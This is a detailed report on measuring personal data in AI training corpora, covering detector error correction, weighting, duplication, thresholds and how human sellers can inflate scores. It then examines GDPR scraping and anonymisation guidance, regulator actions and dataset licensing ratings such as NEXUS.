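Suppose a page has ten facts about Ilse Brandt and two about the rowing club's treasurer. After anonymisation, the model can infer one fact about Brandt and both facts about the treasurer. Collective protection is 1 − 3/12, or 0.75. Individual protection is the average of 0.9 for Brandt and 0 for the treasurer, or 0.45. Collective protection mostly reflects Brandt, because the page has more facts about her, while individual protection gives the treasurer equal weight.

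One tool fully masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers in the court judgments, but collective protection was only 0.33. The facts covered by that score include sex and nationality as well as names, so a score this low doesn't mean an attacker could name most of the people.

Counting people this way requires running a language model on every document, which most builders could afford only for a sample. The method also treats each document separately, so somebody who appears in 50 documents counts as 50 people.

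### Correcting for detector errors

A full correction uses both precision and recall:

identifiers per million tokens = 1,000,000 × matches × precision / (recall × tokens)

Most published rates leave out recall, which is the same as assuming that the detector misses nothing. This can change the comparison between A and B. If the detector finds 90% of the addresses in A but 20% in B, perhaps because B's authors often write "[at]" for the @ sign, both corpora actually contain 80 addresses per million tokens.

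A score based on documents needs its own error check. Corpus A has 4,000 false matches, so at least 6,000 of its 10,000 flagged documents contain a real address. Corpus B has 12,000 false matches, which could account for nearly all of its 8,000 flagged documents, so the share of its documents with no real address could be anywhere from 92% to almost 100%. To narrow that range, an auditor has to label a sample of flagged documents instead of a sample of matches.

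### Weights by type

An email address in a shop's footer and a passport number each count as one match, which most people would consider wrong. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) describes a simple and a weighted score for profiles of social media users. The simple score gives a profile one point for each of five risk categories it falls into. One profile got four points because it fell into every category except age or demographic details. The weighted score lets some categories count more than others.

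The choice of weights can change which corpus scores worse. Suppose A also has 50 real passport numbers, or 0.1 per million tokens, and B has 500, or 1 per million. If an email address counts as 1 and a passport number as 10, A scores 73 and B scores 26. If a passport number counts as 100, A scores 82 and B scores 116. The order flips at a passport weight of about 62, and there is no good evidence on whether a passport number is 30 or 90 times as dangerous as an email address. The risk scale of Subramani and colleagues, from low to extreme, doesn't help because it only ranks the types.

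Oh and colleagues give every type of personal data equal weight and acknowledge this as a limitation. They recommend reporting results separately for each level of sensitivity. That seems better than a weighted total, because readers can weight separate figures themselves but can't recover them from a total.

Another option is to grade whole documents. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (2025) has language models rate how private a text is on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings can distinguish a diagnosis from a business phone number and reflect indirect clues. But the models give no reasons, as instructed, so an auditor who disagrees with a rating can't find out what produced it.

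### Copies

A builder can count every copy of an address or count each address once. If A's owner removed repeated text until each of the 2,000 strings occurred only once, A's raw rate would fall from 80 to about 4 per million tokens. A model trained on the deduplicated corpus would probably memorise fewer addresses, but the corpus would still contain personal data about the same people.

Average repetition is a poor substitute for the full distribution. A's average of 20 could mean that every string occurs 20 times, or that one address in a website's footer occurs 38,001 times and the other 1,999 strings occur once each. It helps to report how many strings occur at least some number of times, for example 16, where verbatim reproduction became noticeable in one of the Hubble experiments. In A, this count could be anything from 1 to 2,000. In B, it can't exceed 333, because 20,000 matches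 across 15,000 strings include only 5,000 repeats, and each string that occurs at least 16 times accounts for at least 15 of them.

### Thresholds

To accept or reject a corpus, a buyer also needs a limit. If the limit is 70 correct matches per million tokens, A's estimated rate of 72 is just above it. But if the precision of 0.9 comes from a random sample of 100 matches, the 95% interval for A's rate is about 67 to 77, so the true rate could be on either side of the limit. The buyer should label more matches before rejecting A. B's interval, about 12 to 20, is well below the limit.

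A limit on a rate also allows more personal data in a larger corpus. A limit of ten addresses per million tokens allows 5,000 addresses in a corpus the size of A and 150 million in one of 15 trillion tokens. For passwords and bank details, a limit on the total makes more sense, and that limit may have to be zero.

### One number or several

The European standards body ETSI keeps its measures separate. Its *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 of them, including redundancy, uniqueness, anonymity and confidentiality, and gives a formula for each. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, describes a trial on US census data. The data failed on anonymity because age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals, and on confidentiality because sensitive fields were in plain text. These failures need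 different remedies, and an average over all 18 measures might have hidden both.

The census data are a table, so a program can easily count how many people share the same age, race, sex and country. Web text has no such columns, so somebody would first have to extract these facts from sentences, which would introduce errors. For a text corpus, a short list of separate figures for the main types of identifier, plus a few for duplication, is more realistic than 18 formulas.

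A single number is still useful for sorting hundreds of datasets before anyone looks at them closely, but it is much less suitable for making the final decision.

### LatticeFlow's sanitisation score

LatticeFlow's *Training Data Sanitisation* describes a score that a company can compute before training a model on data such as customer support logs. Each sample, usually a document or a conversation turn, gets 1 if it is clean and 0 if it contains sensitive content, and the score is the average. A score of 0.95 means the scorer flagged 5% of the samples, which LatticeFlow warns still poses a meaningful risk of memorisation. In a corpus as large as C4, 5% would be about 18 million documents.

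A sample gets 0 if it contains anything from one or more of eight categories:

- a full name together with a contact detail
- national identifiers, such as passport numbers
- financial account data
- passwords and other secrets
- health data about an identifiable person
- online identifiers, such as IP addresses
- sensitive attributes, such as religion or political opinions
- confidential business data

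This list covers more than most corpus scans do, and the treasurer's hip operation should count if the scorer works out that she is identifiable. But the list is narrower in other respects. Its contact category excludes an email address without a name, so the counts for A and B are not enough to calculate their LatticeFlow scores.

Because each sample gets only 0 or 1, a page with one name and phone number lowers the score as much as a file with a thousand medical histories. A page of internal prices that mentions nobody lowers it by the same amount, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a privacy problem.

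LatticeFlow counts masked values and synthetic substitutes as clean, but a scorer may wrongly flag a realistic substitute as real personal data. LatticeFlow's description of the score doesn't include the scorer's error rates, so it's hard to know how much text scored 1.0 still contains sensitive content.

### GPT-NL's risk levels

The GPT-NL team uses human judgement instead of a formula to assess the risk that remains in a collection for its Dutch corpus after software has removed personal data, harmful language and duplicates. Van Oort and colleagues list harmful language, possible personal information and low quality among the reasons for concern. The team can reject the collection. If it accepts the collection, the risk level helps determine how often the text is repeated in training, and high-risk collections are generally repeated less.

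Linking the level to repetition is sensible because repetition affects memorisation. If the software missed 1,000 phone numbers in a collection, four passes over that collection train the model on each of them four times. But the same rule makes a wrong "low" rating more harmful, because the team is likely to repeat that collection more. Van Oort and colleagues give no formula for converting a level into a number of repetitions. A single level also combines different problems, so a buyer can't tell from "high" alone whether a collection contains private letters or badly scanned newspapers.

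GPT-NL's public metadata file is more informative than a single level because it gives ratings for relevance and quality, the reasons for them, and written comments on personal data. One entry covers six sources from the Dutch Language Institute. According to the comments, one source has no personal data and another has conversations from about 50 years ago. A third may have personal details from phone calls, though the speakers knew that the recordings would be distributed for research and development. The comments treat the question as irrelevant for the two sources of medieval texts. However, the comments describe the original text, so they don't show what remains after cleaning.

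### How a bad corpus gets a good score

Averages can hide a few dangerous documents. If one document in a million is a leaked file on 50,000 patients and the rest are clean, the LatticeFlow score is 0.999999. A corpus of a million club pages, 50,000 of which each give a secretary's name and phone number, scores lower, at 0.95. An auditor can catch the leaked file by reading the documents with the most matches, as Subramani and colleagues did for C4, if the detector recognises something in the file.

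Weak detectors produce good scores too. Let p be the share of documents that really contain sensitive content, r the share of these that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless documents that it flags by mistake. The clean share it reports is:

score = 1 − [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose 5% of the documents are sensitive. A detector that flags 95% of the sensitive documents and 2% of the harmless ones gives a score of 0.93. A detector that flags only 40% of the sensitive documents and no harmless ones gives 0.98. A seller who can choose the detector therefore has a reason to use the second one, which gives a higher score because it misses more sensitive documents and flags no harmless ones.

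Sellers can also improve a score without making anyone safer. Cutting documents into pieces raises the clean share, as with B. Adding 500 million tokens of old novels without email addresses would lower A's rate from 72 to 36 per million while leaving every address in place. A seller who knows which detector the buyer uses can remove only what that detector finds. The simplest method is to choose the most flattering measure. A's owner could truthfully advertise 99% clean documents, and B's owner could truthfully advertise half as many matches per token as A.

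To defend themselves, buyers can settle on the formula before they see any results, ask for totals (which padding doesn't reduce) as well as rates, and run a different detector from the seller's on a random sample that the seller hasn't seen.

### The minimum a published score should state

California and the European Union require some AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that such rules won't create accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems stay hidden. A corpus score published without its method has the same weakness. The GPT-NL project offers a good model for part of the solution. It keeps a versioned record of its software and settings, so the team can trace each cleaned dataset to the configuration that produced it (de Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues, 2025,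 *Data Curation Pipeline*).

Raw counts matter as much as the settings. The mistake in the rates for C4, OSCAR and mC4-en is easy to find because Elazar and colleagues also published the matches, the precision and the token totals. The table lists the minimum information that should accompany a score, with invented entries for corpus A.

| Item | What to state | Example for corpus A |
|---|---|---|
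| Text | Version, date and stage of cleaning | Version 2, November 2026, before redaction and deduplication |
| Size | Documents, tokens, the tokeniser, and what counts as a document | 1,000,000 web pages; 500 million tokens; name of the tokeniser |
| Coverage | Types searched for and important types left out | Email addresses only; no names, phone numbers or health data |
| Detector | Name, version and settings | Link to the exact code and configuration |
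| Counts | For each type: matches, documents with a match, distinct strings and frequent strings | 40,000; 10,000; 2,000; 150 strings with at least 16 copies |
| Errors | Precision and recall, with sample sizes and intervals | Precision 0.90 from 100 random matches (0.84 to 0.96); recall not measured |
| Duplicates | Method, threshold and scope of the search, and the result | Exact copies across all sources; 12% of documents removable |
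| Formula | Calculation, weights and cut-off, and when the scorer chose them | Correct matches per million tokens; no weights; limit of 70, set before the scan |
| Breakdown | Results by source and language, and the documents with the most matches | One forum has 31,000 of the matches; the top document is a membership list |

The seller shouldn't publish the membership list. A buyer needs only a description of the document and its number of matches to ask about it.

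## Judging a score against data protection law

Data protection law governs what organisations do with a text, which a corpus score doesn't measure. Two developers can train on the same corpus, with the same score, and only one of them may be acting lawfully. A score can help a developer show how carefully it filtered the data, but not where the text came from, why the developer wanted it or whether anyone told the people mentioned in it about its use.

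### What the GDPR requires

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing includes collecting, storing and deleting. A developer that buys a scraped corpus is normally the controller for its own use of the text, while the scraper is responsible for the scraping. The table lists the main questions a controller has to answer and what a text scan can contribute.

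| Question | GDPR article | What a scan can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the corpus contain personal data? | 4 | That it does, if some matches are correct | That it doesn't |
| For what purpose does the developer use it? | 5 | Nothing | The developer's plans |
| On what legal basis? | 6 | How much personal data is left after filtering | What people could expect when the text went online |
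| Did people receive notice? | 13 and 14 | Whether the text has addresses for reaching them | Whether anyone told them |
| Did the developer limit the data to what it needs? | 5 | Which identifiers the filters removed or missed | Whether it needed the pages at all |
| Are the data accurate? | 5 | Malformed numbers and addresses | Whether a number is still current |
| Are any of the data sensitive? | 9 | Passages that a model flags as health, religion and so on | Whether an exception applies |
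| Can people exercise their rights? | 15 to 22 | Where a known name or number occurs | Whether the developer answers requests |

A search is more useful than a score for handling individual requests. If Ilse Brandt asks a developer to delete her data, the developer needs to find every page with her number, including near-copies, and an average over the corpus doesn't show where those pages are.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, gives two contrasting examples of the duty to inform people about the use of their data in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). In one, a developer collects up to 20 years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers. Contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, so a public notice is enough, along with other safeguards. In the other,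 a developer collects recent posts by 5,000 members of a closed group, with full names and email addresses, and has to inform each of them. A high number of email addresses can therefore mean a heavier duty to inform people, because the developer has the means to reach them. But the EDPB considers the dataset as a whole, including the number of people and the age of the data.

### Whether a redacted corpus still contains personal data

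Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, and the EDPB sets out how to test for anonymity in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another draft. The chance of identifying someone doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. A dataset passes if it meets three criteria:

- **No record isolation.** The data contain no unique combination of details about one person.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can connect the data to other records about the same person.
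- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to reach a specific conclusion that affects a person and doesn't follow from general knowledge.

Failing a criterion isn't conclusive, but it calls for further analysis. The rowing club's page probably fails the first criterion even after redaction, because the club has only one treasurer and she has had a hip operation. It fails the second as long as the original is online, since anyone can paste a sentence from the corpus into a search engine and find the original. Most redacted web text has this second problem, however good the detector is.

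The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, as the EU's highest court confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the commenters it would do so. The court accepted that such data may be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify anyone. But the agency could identify the commenters when it collected the data, so it had to tell them who would receive their comments, even if the data were anonymous to Deloitte.

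A corpus seller that keeps the key to its codes is in a similar position to the agency. The buyer may hold anonymous data while the seller still has to name the buyer in its privacy notice. As the EDPB points out, the data no longer counts as anonymous for the buyer if the buyer is likely to pass it to somebody who can identify people. An open corpus gains little from the ruling, because anyone can download it, including people who could identify someone in it, such as investigative journalists or neighbours who know the treasurer.

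A high score doesn't make a corpus anonymous. The EDPB treats a mixed dataset as containing personal data unless the holder handles the personal and anonymous parts separately. Even if an auditor found no personal data in 3,000 random documents from a redacted copy of C4, up to about 365,000 documents in that copy could still contain some. The seller can report the sample result, but shouldn't call the corpus "anonymous" or "de-identified" based on it. The EDPB warns controllers not to use those words while people are still identifiable.

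Redaction itself needs a legal basis, because the developer is processing personal data even while removing the data. If a developer had no right to collect a set of medical records, running a detector over them doesn't make the collection lawful, though redacting them quickly may limit the harm.

### The three-part test for scraping

The EDPB adopted the scraping guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026. Comments closed on 30 October, and in mid-November the EDPB's consultation page still offered only version 1. *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, a practitioner's analysis from the privacy association IAPP, says major changes are unlikely. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they indicate how regulators will read the GDPR. They cover private developers that scrape the web or buy scraped data. Brokers that only sell datasets are outside their scope but still subject to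 the GDPR.

A developer can rarely rely on consent, because it has no contact with most of the people in a web corpus. Putting a page online isn't consent to scraping, and nor is the absence of a robots.txt file, in which a site's owner tells automated visitors what to avoid. Most private developers therefore rely on *legitimate interest* under Article 6(1)(f), which has three conditions:

1. The developer, or somebody else, has a legitimate interest. It must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Building a conversational assistant can qualify. For a general-purpose model with no settled use, the EDPB recommends stating the aim of the development, such as whether it is commercial or scientific.
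2. The processing is necessary for that interest. No less intrusive method would work equally well.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't outweigh the developer's interest. This is the balancing test.

Experiments can help with the second condition. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on deduplicated C4 was no worse at predicting new text, which makes it hard to argue that a developer needed all the copies. A developer could test identifiers the same way by training two small models, one on the original text and one on the same text with phone numbers replaced by tags. If the second model is just as good, the real numbers probably weren't necessary.

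The balancing test depends on the type of data, how the developer collected them, the likely effects on people and what those people could reasonably expect. Suppose Ilse Brandt posts the same training plan, with her phone number, on two platforms. One is open to everybody and tells its users that others may scrape their posts. The other blocks scrapers and states that nobody may use its users' data to develop AI. By the EDPB's reasoning, she could expect scraping on the first platform but not on the second. Any score based on the text alone would be the same for both posts.

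### Low scores and unlawful processing

A hypothetical corpus contains 2,000 posts from a support forum for people with a rare disease. Members write under their own names, and only logged-in members can read the posts. They describe symptoms, treatments and family history but give no email addresses, phone numbers or other formatted identifiers. A pattern-based scan correctly reports zero matches per million tokens.

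A developer that scraped this forum without telling its members would have trouble with nearly every question in the table. The posts are health data about named people. The members had good reason to expect that outsiders wouldn't read their posts, and the developer could have trained a general chatbot without them.

A better scanner would detect the names and diseases. LatticeFlow's score, for example, counts health data about an identifiable person and would flag most of the posts. But if a language model then rewrote the posts thoroughly enough to raise the score to 1.0, the new score would describe only the rewritten text, and the developer would still have collected private health information without a good legal basis.

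### High scores and lawful processing

A hypothetical corpus contains 10,000 press releases from town councils, averaging 500 tokens each. Every release ends with a press officer's name, office phone number and work email address. The corpus has 2,000 correct email matches per million tokens, 40 times the rate in C4.

The councils publish these details so that strangers will use them, and in this example their sites permit scraping. The developer publishes a list of its sources, lets officers object before training starts and tests the finished model for memorised numbers. The effect on a press officer is probably small, so the balancing test could well favour the developer. Some of the addresses that a detector counts may not be personal data at all, because an address such as press@town.example usually relates to an office rather than a person.

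This corpus would still be easier to defend without the phone numbers. A language model learns little of value from thousands of real office numbers, and the EDPB lists phone numbers among the data that pattern matching can filter out. The fact that personal data is public also doesn't establish what people expect. The EDPB gives the example of an online directory where anybody can look up a name, address and contact details, and warns that the people listed may not realise how accessible these are. Using a directory of residents could be much harder to justify legally than using the press releases, even if both produced the same count.

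For somebody who uses a score to decide what to check, relying on a low count is the more serious of the two errors, because a low count is no good reason to skip the questions about source, notice and sensitive data. A high count of correct matches at least leads them to real personal data, which the developer should be able to justify.

### Credit for documented filtering

Developers can reasonably reply that nobody can collect a large web corpus without any personal data, so compliance has to depend on the precautions they take, and that a scan is one of the few precautions that leave a measurable record. In *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the law firm Reed Smith similarly considers developers significantly more likely to satisfy the balancing test if they filter and pseudonymise data, publish their sources, offer opt-outs and limit memorisation.

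The EDPB's draft supports this reply by listing "syntax-based filtering mechanisms", such as regular expressions, among the measures for data minimisation, the duty to process no more personal data than necessary. But it also says that measures count in the balancing test when they go beyond what the law already requires. A strict regulator could therefore treat a basic phone number filter as the minimum and give it no extra weight.

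Data minimisation and mitigation overlap in the EDPB's draft. It says that excluding certain types of data both helps with minimisation and limits the effect on people, and it lists prompt deletion of unnecessary data as a mitigating measure. It also names deduplication as one way to limit memorisation. The draft's most favourable example is a text model trained only on freely accessible pages whose content people have manifestly made public. The developer respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, restricts problematic output, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. The EDPB thinks the balancing test may generally be met in this case, and it sets no maximum number of identifiers.

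A developer should probably expect little credit for running a standard email pattern and more for steps that others skip, such as leaving out forums about illness, using a model to find names near phone numbers, or letting people opt out before the crawl. The record of these steps matters as much as a final score. It should list the detector, its error rates, the date of each step and the number of passages removed from each source. "We removed 1.2 million phone numbers and estimate that 15% remain" is more useful to a regulator than "99.8% clean".

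The EDPB expects developers to decide what data they need before they start scraping and, for instance, to exclude sites used mainly by children and sites that clearly oppose scraping. A filter that runs during collection keeps the data it catches out of the corpus. A score computed just before a sale can't replace either step, though it may show that a filter failed.

### Sensitive data collected by accident

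Health, religion, political opinion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects are *special categories* under Article 9. Processing data about them is illegal without both a legal basis, such as legitimate interest, and an applicable exception. One exception covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves. It doesn't clearly cover the treasurer's hip operation, because the club published that information.

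Any broad crawl will pick up some such data. To deal with this, the EDPB turns to *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling on search engines. The court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant checking a result when somebody complained about it. The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can sometimes cover a developer, on four conditions:

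- The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
- The developer collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite trying to avoid them.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell whether, and how far, the data include sensitive information.
- The developer takes measures to prevent such information from spreading.

The measures range from filtering before collection to monitoring the finished system's output. The developer must also delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies them.

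The comparison with a search engine is open to challenge, because a search engine can remove a link but a developer can't easily remove what a model has learned. The third condition may also become harder to satisfy as detectors improve. In the tests by Vats and colleagues, a language model already found far more of the most sensitive items than Presidio did. The EDPB wants measures to keep up with the state of the art, so a developer that used only pattern matching to scan forum posts may struggle to argue that it couldn't have known about the diagnoses in them.

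A careful scan can also create a duty to act. If a developer records that 5% of its documents contain health data and trains on them anyway, the scan results become evidence against the developer. That shouldn't discourage scanning, since the data would be in the corpus either way, but the developer needs a deletion plan before scanning.

### From the corpus to the model

*Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection*, by the law firm William Fry, explains that Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models. The EDPB answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024, concluding that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must be very unlikely to reveal training data about people, whether through a deliberate attack or normal use.

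A corpus scan can support a claim of anonymity but cannot prove it. Even if the corpus has no identifiers left, the model may have learned facts about an identifiable person, such as that an organisation's treasurer had an operation. A regulator would therefore also want results from tests on the model itself.

A company that only uses a model can also face enforcement if it fails to check whether the model's developer processed personal data unlawfully, according to Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping*. A seller's corpus score would be weak evidence for that check, so the company should also ask about data sources, notice and legal basis.

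### CommonPool and the American exemption

The 2025 audit *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* combined a scan of the CommonPool dataset with a legal analysis. CommonPool pairs images with captions, so the results don't carry over directly to text corpora. Although its makers had used software to blur faces, the auditors found recognisable faces in the roughly 0.1% of the dataset they examined, along with credit cards, passports, birth certificates and job applications. They traced many of the applications to real people. Some of the CVs revealed disabilities or gave contact details for the applicant's referees.

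The auditors estimated that the blurring software had missed about 102 million faces in the whole dataset. Even if each face was in a different image, only 0.8% of the 12.8 billion items would be affected, so CommonPool could score 99.2% on a test for visible faces. A text scan of the captions could also miss a passport number that appears only in the picture. Checks on corpora of scanned documents have the same weakness if they cover only the extracted text and the seller also supplies the page images.

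In the United States, much of this material may fall outside privacy law, because state laws generally exempt "publicly available" information. California's Consumer Privacy Act exempts information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public, and information from widely distributed media. It also exempts information disclosed by someone the person told, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. Virginia's law has a similar exemption. An American rowing club's web page about its treasurer's surgery might therefore be exempt, although the same information would be sensitive data in Europe.

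The exemption doesn't cover information that somebody published unlawfully, such as a leaked patient file, and California also excludes biometric data that a business collects without the person's knowledge. A scan can't show whether a page was lawfully public. The exemption also allows uses that people didn't have in mind when they published. Somebody who put a CV online in 2012 wanted an employer to read it and could hardly have foreseen a training corpus. The CommonPool auditors argue for rethinking "publicly available" information so that the term no longer gives developers such wide freedom to scrape.

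### The Irish regulator

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has particular influence because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, which it published in September 2026, describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is voluntary and aims to influence products before launch. According to the regulator's announcement (2026), it covered about 180 AI products and services, and most reviews led to recommendations. The regulator's main concerns were transparency and the use of legitimate interest as a basis for training.

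Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that transparency came up in 72% of the decisions by the DPC's supervision team. The regulator told companies that openness after processing cannot make up for failing to inform people beforehand. A score published with a finished model comes too late to meet that duty.

The regulator went further in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026). Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach through users' email and messaging accounts. The regulator said this would not comply with the GDPR, and the companies agreed not to do it. The regulator also warned them not to train on special category data without fully complying with the law.

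The statement is about agents and private messages, not web corpora, but it clearly shows how the source of the data can matter more than their content. A company could replace every name and number in its users' emails and get a perfect score. The regulator's objection would probably still apply, because the company would have to process the private messages to produce the clean version. People who wrote to a user would also not have known that an agent was reading their messages.

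### Critics of the scraping guidelines

Some lawyers think the EDPB asks for more than its own reasoning supports. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected, that models can't easily unlearn it, and that some of the assessments belong partly to other authorities and courts. But it argues that the EDPB's requirements don't always take these limits into account. The criticism is strongest for sensitive data, which developers can't find reliably, and weaker for emails and phone numbers, since developers can label a sample and estimate how many remain.

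Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* objects to giving robots.txt legal weight. Zyte sells scraping services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the problem it raises is real. Site owners write these files, and their users may want something else. Ilse Brandt can't edit the robots.txt file of a platform where she posts. The draft guidelines partly allow for this, because the lack of a robots.txt file doesn't count as her consent. But under the draft, developers should still exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, even if a user would be happy to contribute.

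Privacy campaigners want stricter rules. In its comments on the guidelines, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American group, urged the EDPB to "go further". Filtering a corpus does not guarantee that its use is lawful, which gives some support to that view. If regulators give developers credit for documenting a filter without checking how much it missed, developers have a reason to choose a cheap detector and document it thoroughly.

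### The Digital Omnibus

The law itself may change. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to European digital law, would add an article on AI to the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Under this position, the GDPR would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many already do, but whether the law permits it has been disputed. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the text could still change in the negotiations that follow.

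The privacy group noyb, in *AI*, calls the member states' position "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes for AI. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, in which 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry, and the question may make the change sound bigger than it is, since the law already allows some processing without consent on the basis of legitimate interest.

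The proposal would make the choice of legal basis safer for developers, but it still refers to Article 6(1)(f), which includes the balancing test. Unless the final text changes that, developers will still have to show what they did to protect people, and a well-documented scan will still be part of the evidence.

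## Using scores and ratings in licensing decisions

A developer that pays for text normally gets a copyright licence, which is permission from the copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, to copy and use the work. The licence doesn't include the consent of the people mentioned in the text. Suppose the rowing club puts its website under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse a work, even commercially, if they credit the source. The club can license its sentence about the treasurer's hip operation, but it can't waive her privacy rights. CC BY 4.0 doesn't license privacy or publicity rights, although the licensor agrees not to use its own such rights to block the permitted uses. That agreement doesn't cover anyone else's rights.

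The same gap exists in large web collections. FineWeb-2 contains about 3 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and its open licence allows commercial use. Its makers replaced email addresses and public IP addresses, but names and phone numbers may remain, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on an Italian language model trained partly on FineWeb-2.

An open licence can leave copyright questions unanswered too. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) points out that a dataset's licence may cover only the collection. C4, for example, could have an open licence while each page in it remains under its own author's terms. How the seller got the text also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that courts treat permission to train on a work separately from whether the developer acquired its copy lawfully. Courts have so far leaned towards developers on training, but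 not on unlawful copies. Any text scan would give the same result for a bought copy and a pirated copy of the same novel, although the pirated copy carries more legal risk.

### Paying for copies

Duplicates raise the effective price of new text. Suppose a seller offers 500 million tokens at $100 per million, or $50,000. The buyer finds that 12% of the tokens are in removable copies and that it already has a fifth of the rest. That leaves 352 million new tokens, at an effective price of about $142 per million.

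The seller's duplication rate would reveal only the 12%. To find the other overlap, the buyer has to compare the corpus with its own data. If the seller won't share the text before a sale, the two companies can compare MinHash signatures, as long as they clean the text the same way and use the same hash functions. They should also agree on a similarity threshold before negotiating a discount, because one set too low would count thousands of separate court rulings as copies.

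Copies can also point to text the seller has no right to license. A local newspaper's archive may include thousands of news agency stories, which the newspaper paid to print but may not be allowed to resell for AI training. If a search finds one of these stories on 40 other sites, the buyer has good reason to ask who wrote it. The match alone doesn't show who did, since the other sites may have taken the story from the newspaper. Bylines, dates and the newspaper's contract with the agency are much better evidence.

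### NEXUS: rating a dataset by its sources

Some schemes rate a dataset on its licence terms, personal data and history together. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes NEXUS, a scheme from LG AI Research with 18 criteria. Five cover the licence, four cover the period and territory of use, five cover personal data and security, and four cover other legal risks, such as known lawsuits. Most criteria are scored from 1 (highest risk) to 5 (lowest).

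Sixteen of the 18 criteria have weights, which add up to 100. Disputes over a model's output have the largest weight, 15, and the presence of personal data has a weight of 9. Of the other two criteria, whether a licence exists limits the best class a dataset can get, and the type of licence terms has no weight. A score of at least 4.22 puts a dataset in class A, which is generally suitable for commercial use. Class B starts at 3.51 and is for internal research. Kim and colleagues consider anything in class C unusable for any purpose, including training.

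The published analysis leaves out three of the five criteria on personal data and security: consent, pseudonymised data, and transfers to third parties. Companies mainly use these internally. The two that remain cover the presence of personal data and limits on who may use the dataset, so privacy counts for less in the published ratings than in the full list of criteria.

Many datasets are built from other datasets, so NEXUS traces every source, and the sources of those sources. For each criterion, it then takes the worst score found in the dataset or any of these sources. In this invented example, a question-and-answer dataset draws on a forum archive and a news archive. The calculation assumes that every licence allows commercial use and that the overall score is a weighted average of the 13 weighted criteria in the published analysis.

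| Criterion (weight) | Question set | Forum archive | News archive | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to modify the data (10) | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Possible disputes over output (15) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Rights to the output (8) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Personal data (9) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Method of collection (8) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Known disputes (10) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven other criteria (29 in total) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
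| **Overall score** | 4.38 | 3.87 | 3.76 | 3.25 |
| **Class** | A-3 | B-1 | B-1 | C-1 |

The question set looks fit for commercial use to a buyer who reads only the set's own terms. Each archive on its own would be suitable for internal research. When NEXUS combines the worst values, the question set falls into class C, although none of the three is in that class by itself.

This is harsh but defensible, because a buyer who trains on the whole set faces both the lawsuit over the news archive and uncertainty about the right to modify the forum posts. Ignoring quantity is harder to defend, since one forum post in a million documents lowers the score as much as half a million posts. The rating is therefore more useful for finding the source of a problem than for pricing the dataset. Here, removing either archive would bring the question set back to B-1, and removing both might restore its A-3.

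Kim and colleagues traced 3,612 popular datasets and found 17,429 separate items, including the datasets, their sources, and the software and AI models used to make them. Of 2,852 datasets that looked commercially usable judging by their own licence terms, only 605 (21%) still did after tracing. This suggests that a dataset's own licence is little guide to its sources. The 21% figure depends on LG's weights and its worst-value rule, so it doesn't mean a court would find the other 79% unlawful.

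### Accuracy and missing information

An AI agent does the tracing. Kim and colleagues tested it on 216 datasets against answers that five legal experts had agreed on. They measured accuracy as the Jaccard similarity between an answer and the experts' list.

| | AI agent | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a dataset's sources | 81.0% | 64.2% |
| Finding licence terms | 95.8% | 87.7% |
| Time per dataset | 53 seconds | 40 minutes |
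| Cost per dataset | $0.29 | $207 |

The agent was better than the lawyers at finding documents, and far cheaper. The test didn't measure whether the agent's risk scores were right, and a lawyer's judgement matters more for assessing risk than for finding documents.

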